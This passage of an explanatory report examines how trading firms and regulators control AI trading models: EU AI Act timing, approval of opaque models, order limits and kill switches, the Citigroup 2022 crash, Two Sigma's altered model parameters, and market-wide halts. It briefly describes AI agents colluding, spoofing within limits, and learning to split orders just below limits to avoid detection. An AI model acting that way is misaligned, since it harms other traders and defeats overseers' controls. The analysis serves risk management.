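The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The delay will matter for trading models only if the EU adds them to Annex III.

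If that happened, firms would have to keep automatic logs, and the people using a system would need enough information to interpret its output. Human overseers would have to understand the system's abilities and limits, and be able to override or stop it. Glah points out that the Act doesn't prescribe Shapley values or any other method of explanation. A chart might help someone interpret an output, but it would not describe the conditions in which the model fails.

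The AI Act's focus on credit and insurance makes some sense, because when a bank refuses a loan, a particular person is affected and may want a reason. The harm from a bad trading model is spread across a market, and an explanation afterwards does little for anyone who sold at the lowest prices. But this is a reason to understand trading models before they trade, and the Act leaves that to the older rules.

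One of the Act's general duties could apply to a trading firm now. Companies that use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", roughly the ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Before the July 2026 regulation weakened this duty, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The much older RTS 6 is stricter for trading staff, since it requires firms to employ people with the necessary skills and to evaluate those skills regularly.

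The Act can also require a firm to disclose its use of AI when a system deals directly with people. This might cover a chatbot that takes clients' orders, but telling clients they are talking to a machine would not explain how it trades.

### How firms approve opaque models

A model also has to satisfy the firm that owns it. In *Explainable AI Methods in Finance*, a set of slides for a London conference, Bianchi (2025) told an audience of quantitative traders that risk committees and compliance departments were blocking models that did well in historical tests. His example of the problem was a £100 million position that nobody could explain.

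According to Risk.net's October 2025 article on the conference, *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, models that are hard to understand take longer to approve for live trading. Bianchi, a finance academic at Queen Mary University of London, said that explanation tools could shorten approval if firms used several together. He recommended Shapley values to explain individual predictions and surrogate models for general behaviour. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the complex one.

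The article gives no approval times, with or without these tools, so the evidence that they speed up approval is mostly Bianchi's judgement. It reports that the calculations usually take minutes, and hours for the most complex models. But a fast calculation can still mislead. Shapley values have the problems described earlier, and a surrogate may imitate a model well on ordinary days and badly on stressed ones. If 2% of days were stressed, a decision tree that matched a network on every calm day and no stressed day would still match it on 98% of days. A risk committee that saw only the 98% might approve the model without knowing that the tree doesn't show how it behaves under stress.

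Bianchi's tools make it easier to offer some explanation of a complex model. But his claim that the choice between explainable models and effective ones is a "false dilemma" seems too optimistic if explaining a model means being able to predict what it will do in new conditions.

Firms have long differed in how much opacity they accept. An older Risk.net article, *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability*, reported that the asset manager BlackRock had shelved work on some neural-network models of liquidity risk because they were hard to interpret. It also reported that some managers wanted a strong economic reason for using an algorithm, while others saw no need for one.

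The Dutch regulator's study of four high-frequency firms, based on evidence from 2022, found that most of their algorithms for trading shares and futures already used machine learning. Opacity had therefore not kept learned models out of live trading at these firms. They trade with their own money and hold many positions only briefly, so they can judge a model by its results more quickly than a manager who has to explain a large position to clients. Many of the learned components also only supplied forecasts to ordinary code. The sample is small and from one country, and practice may have changed since.

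A risk committee could demand more than a chart by asking the developers to write down, before a test, how the model will respond to, say, a 3% fall in the market, a frozen data feed or a large order that someone places and then cancels. Someone else would then run the test and compare the results with the predictions. This would take longer than calculating Shapley values, but developers who had misunderstood their model would have a harder time getting it approved.

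## Limits and kill switches as a substitute for explanation

Developers can write down how a model will respond to a shock only if they understand it fairly well. FMSB argues that firms should depend less on such understanding. It expects explanations of complex models to have practical limits, because a firm may be unable to trace an output to particular inputs. It therefore recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring their models' outputs and on independent controls proportionate to the harm a bad output could do.

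FMSB gives the example of a price forecast. Even if nobody knows why a model forecast a rise, anyone can check afterwards whether the price rose. FMSB's members would save money if regulators accepted this argument. That doesn't make it wrong, but checking forecasts afterwards works only for conditions that come up often. A model could forecast well on 249 ordinary days and fail badly on the 250th. The argument therefore depends heavily on the controls that can stop an order before it reaches the market.

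### How limits work without an explanation

Suppose a trading agent buys and sells a share priced at $100. Its firm might set these controls:

| Control | Example of a limit | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 2% of the latest price | An order to buy at $103 |
| Order size limit | 1,000 shares | A single order for 5,000 shares |
| Position limit | 10,000 shares | An order for 1,000 shares when the agent already holds 9,500 |
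| Loss limit | $20,000 a day | All new orders once the agent has lost that much |
| Kill switch | Used by a person, or automatically | All new orders, and any orders still waiting in the market |

The first three are pre-trade controls like the currency dealer's. They need only the order, the latest price and the agent's current holding, so they work the same way for a neural network, a ten-line program or a person.

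They also cap the firm's risk. With a limit of 10,000 shares at $100, the agent can never have more than about $1 million at stake. The loss limit gives a weaker guarantee. If the price suddenly drops 5% while the agent holds 10,000 shares, the firm loses $50,000, despite the $20,000 limit. The limit then stops the agent from trading, but the firm still owns the shares and someone has to decide what to do with them.

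The ceiling applies to the firm's own losses, and an agent can harm other traders while staying well below it. An agent that spoofs the market with 900-share orders would pass every check in the table. In the collusion experiments, the agents earned extra profits by trading less than they would have if they had competed, so a size limit would not have affected them either.

FMSB accepts part of this criticism. It says firms would need additional controls to detect prohibited patterns of behaviour by learning agents like its hypothetical bond trader. Someone has to specify those patterns in advance, which is feasible for spoofing but harder for conduct that nobody has thought of. FMSB also concedes that it would be hard to judge whether the controls on such autonomous agents were reasonably designed.

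### The mistaken basket of 2 May 2022

The Nordic crash of 2 May 2022 shows how such controls can work. It began when a mistake at Citigroup's London-based trading arm sent orders to exchanges in 13 European countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the events in detail.

On a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The tool that traders often used to work out such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The system had one field for the value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

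The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56, a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

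| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | | $58 million |
| Entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
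| **Sold** | **283, nearly all in part** | **$1.4 billion** |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, though that was still 24 times the intended amount. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and in May 2024 the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

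### Why the limits let so much through

The hard blocks applied to each stock's order separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. But the average order in the mistaken basket was $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was some 12,000 times what the trader needed.

No hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the crash, and the FCA concluded that a similar block would have prevented the incident. A soft block was set at $100 million, but it relied on market data that was missing that morning. Its warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and the trader could see it only by scrolling to the bottom of the list. The missing data had therefore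 disabled both the trader's own check and the most relevant warning. A safer system would refuse any basket whose value it can't calculate.

Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the total sold.

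Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff instead phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, which was 20 minutes after the trader had noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the basket.

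This was a human error, so the case can't show how well limits contain a learned agent, but it does support FMSB on one point. The selling algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, so even a perfect explanation of it would not have prevented the error. A single well-placed limit would have stopped the whole basket, and the existing blocks stopped $248 billion of orders without any information about why the trader had sent them.

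But a typing error is an easy test. The basket was more than 7,000 times too large, and a trader who makes such a mistake will cancel the order once they notice it. A learned agent's bad orders might be normal in size. If its training penalised rejected orders, it might also learn to split a large trade into pieces just below the limit. Hard limits would still cap its total position, but they would be much less likely to reveal that anything was wrong.

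The right limit also depends on what happens to an order after it passes the check. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion, accompanied by a 4% fall, while working through $189 billion of orders. At the same proportional pace, a basket at a $4 billion limit would have led to sales of only about $30 million in the same 14 minutes. The limit would offer much less protection if a trader sent the $4 billion directly to exchanges. To find such gaps, a firm has to follow test orders through the whole chain of systems. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately.

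### When the controls themselves fail

FMSB believes existing controls already manage many AI risks well. Citigroup's record suggests that how well they do so depends heavily on the firm. The PRA had been raising concerns about Citigroup's controls since 2018, and the bank's internal auditors had also repeatedly found weaknesses.

In May 2021, Citigroup's systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. Four months earlier, the firm had decided to switch off a check that another system was already performing. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the controls on duplicate orders, volume and price. The disabled controls sent no alerts, so the people monitoring the algorithm saw nothing wrong, and the exchange noticed the problem first. By the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the original order, the system had generated 1,066,493 smaller ones, about half an hour's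 worth at that rate.

A control can therefore be outside the model and still fail without anyone noticing. One remedy is to test each control every morning with a harmless order that it should reject, and to delay trading if the order gets through. Like the controls themselves, this test doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

A limit can cause losses even when it works. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of the same company at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its €20 million limit, but Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and resubmitted it, and the first 2 million shares went through with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost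 $2.7 million. Rejecting an order is safe only if nothing else depends on it. If an agent buys one share and sells another to limit its risk, a limit that blocks one of the orders could leave it with only half of the trade.

### A change inside the model

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades using computer models. The SEC (2025) announced on 16 January that the firm would pay $90 million in civil penalties, mainly for failing to deal with known weaknesses in how it protected those models. During the investigation, Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

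Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that in June 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Two Sigma reversed the changes before the market opened, let only certain engineers access the parameters, and required written requests for further changes. But between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller changed 14 models that were trading with real money. He made some of the changes undetected. He requested others through the official process, knowing that nobody would examine them properly.

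US prosecutors charged the modeller with fraud and money laundering in September 2025. According to Foley's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025), they allege that when the firm discovered what he had done, he changed the parameters again to hide it.

The parameters he changed controlled decorrelation, meaning how far a model's forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's other models. With less decorrelation, a model becomes more like the others. A firm wants its models to differ because their losses are then less likely to come at the same time. If *n* models each have a daily volatility of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their combined volatility is

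σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ).

Suppose 14 models each have a daily volatility of $100,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, their combined volatility is about $570,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about $1,020,000. The firm's risk nearly doubles, although each model trades the same amounts as before.

Order limits would not have caught this. Each order could have had an ordinary price and size, and each model could have stayed within its position limit. A limit on the firm's total risk might have caught a large enough increase, but it wouldn't have shown that someone had changed the models. It would also have missed changes that altered which clients gained and which lost but left total risk the same.

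It would have worked better for software to compare the parameters in use with the last approved version each morning and block any model that didn't match. This would have caught the changes that nobody had approved. Catching the changes he requested would also have required a modest understanding of the models. A reviewer would have needed to know what a lower decorrelation parameter does, or at least to run the old and new versions on the same data and compare their forecasts with those of the other models.

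### Many agents acting alike

Each control described so far protects a single firm. Hall (2024), a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, was more concerned about what happens when many firms use similar agents. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall described two hypothetical agents.

The first, "Val", looks for assets whose price differs from their true value. If Val does this better than people, investors will move their money to agents like it, and firms will gradually settle on the same design. Prices would be more accurate in normal times, but if one agent handled a surprise badly, the others probably would too. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after many firms had copied its methods.

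The second agent, "Flo", predicts what other traders are about to do. Flo might learn that it profits most in unstable markets, and therefore trade in ways that make a shock worse. Its behaviour on an ordinary day would not reveal this.

Hall concluded that trading agents need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. Like FMSB, he doubted that simple explanations could be trusted, because the same explanation can fit several networks that behave differently. But he was stricter than FMSB, arguing that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever the simplified account leaves out, and so needs a deeper understanding of the model. He also wanted firms to use stress tests to search for hidden tendencies like Flo's, as well as to check whether the firm would survive.

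FMSB agrees that similar agents could withdraw from a market at the same moment. It sees this as the same problem any highly automated trading system poses, and expects validation, monitoring and testing to deal with it. But firms mostly run these checks on their own models, so two firms could each approve an agent that sells when volatility doubles, without either knowing about the other's agent.

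Hall also pointed out that similar stop-loss rules can themselves make traders act alike. Suppose five firms own the same share. Their loss limits force them to sell after falls of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, and each firm's sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. If bad news lowers the price by 2%, the first firm sells and the fall reaches 3%. The second firm then sells, and so on until all five have sold and the price is down 7%, even though each limit worked as its firm intended. If the news had lowered the price by only 1.9%, none of them would have sold.

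The outcome depends on how much each sale moves the price. If each sale had lowered it by half a point, the first firm's sale would have brought the total fall to 2.5% and the selling would have stopped. No firm could work this out from its own records, because it would need to know the other firms' limits and holdings.

Officials have become more worried since Hall's speech. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski).

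The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, stated that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control individual agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee is also concerned about agents that all work as intended. The committee still considers agents to be in limited use in critical parts of the financial system. In the Bank's survey with the FCA, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, though these figures cover all uses, not just trading.

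### Stopping the whole market

If the danger comes from many firms at once, a market-wide control is an obvious response. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She presented this as a question to explore and gave no design. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz (2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

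The design would depend heavily on what triggers it. A circuit breaker, like the one that paused E-mini trading in May 2010, responds to price moves whatever their cause. A switch for faulty AI models would require someone to decide, probably within minutes, that such models were the cause. In 2010, regulators took 12 days to publish even preliminary findings. In 2022, Citigroup's staff were looking for the cause of a fall that their firm's orders were driving. A switch that depends on the cause therefore still requires an explanation, and leaves far less time to find one.

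Regulators could avoid this problem by stopping all AI agents whenever prices move too far. They would first need to know which orders came from AI agents, which is hard to decide when many trading systems combine learned forecasts with ordinary code. Stopping the agents would also remove buyers, not only sellers. In the small order book from the first section, buyers want 300 shares at $99.99, 500 at $99.98 and 400 at $99.97. Suppose an AI market maker placed the first two orders. If a switch cancels them, someone selling 300 shares gets $99.97 instead of $99.99, and someone selling 500 can sell only 400 at the prices shown. In a real market where agents supplied most of the bids, switching them off could start the crash the switch was meant to prevent.

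Stopping everyone from trading avoids this imbalance but also blocks people who have to trade. Suppose a hedge fund buys £100 million of government bonds with £5 million of its own money and £95 million of borrowed money, and its lenders let it own bonds worth up to 20 times its own money. If the bonds fall by 2%, to £98 million, the fund has only £3 million of its own left. It may now own only £60 million of bonds, so it must sell £38 million.

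The Bank of England's November report warns that forced sales of this kind could amplify market moves, disrupt markets and pass stress back to the banks that lend to the funds. A halt would prevent the fund from selling its bonds, but its lenders would still want their money. The fund might fail to pay, or it might sell other assets in markets that were still open, which would spread the fall. But if twenty such funds were selling at once into a market with few buyers, a short halt would give buyers time to arrive and lenders time to agree to wait.

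The length of the halt therefore matters a great deal. A five-second pause does a forced seller almost no harm, and it may be long enough for trading programs to recalculate and return. A halt lasting an afternoon would give people time to investigate, but many payments would fall due before it ended. Traders could also change their behaviour if they expect a halt. A trader who thinks the market will close after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, and an agent trained in a simulator with such a rule could learn to do the same.

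The Bank is trying to study these effects before they occur. In a letter to parliament in the spring, it denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach and described tests of herding among AI agents (*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, Insurance Journal, 2026). It is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. One of the joint projects, Logos, uses AI agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

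Breeden suggested that this work could also test possible safeguards. For example, researchers could run the same shock with no halt, a five-minute halt and a one-hour halt, and compare how far prices fell and how many funds failed to pay. The results would be useful only if the simulation included borrowers who have to sell, lenders who demand repayment and other markets where the selling could continue. Without these, a halt would appear to do no harm, and the longest halt would probably look best.
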